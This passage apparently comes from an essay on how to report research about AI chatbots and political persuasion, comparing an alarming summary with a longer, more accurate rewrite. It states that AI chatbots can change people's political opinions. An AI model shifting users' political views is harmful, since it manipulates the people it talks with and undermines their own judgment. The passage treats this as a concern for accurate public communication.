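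The rewrite is about ten times as long and much less frightening. It no longer implies that a machine knows the reader's secrets or that somebody has stolen an election. It also no longer offers a simple culprit or a simple remedy, since restricting personal data would barely reduce the effect. Few people would share it, and a newspaper would probably quote only the first sentence, so that sentence has to be true on its own. "AI chatbots can change people's political opinions" is still a reason for concern.
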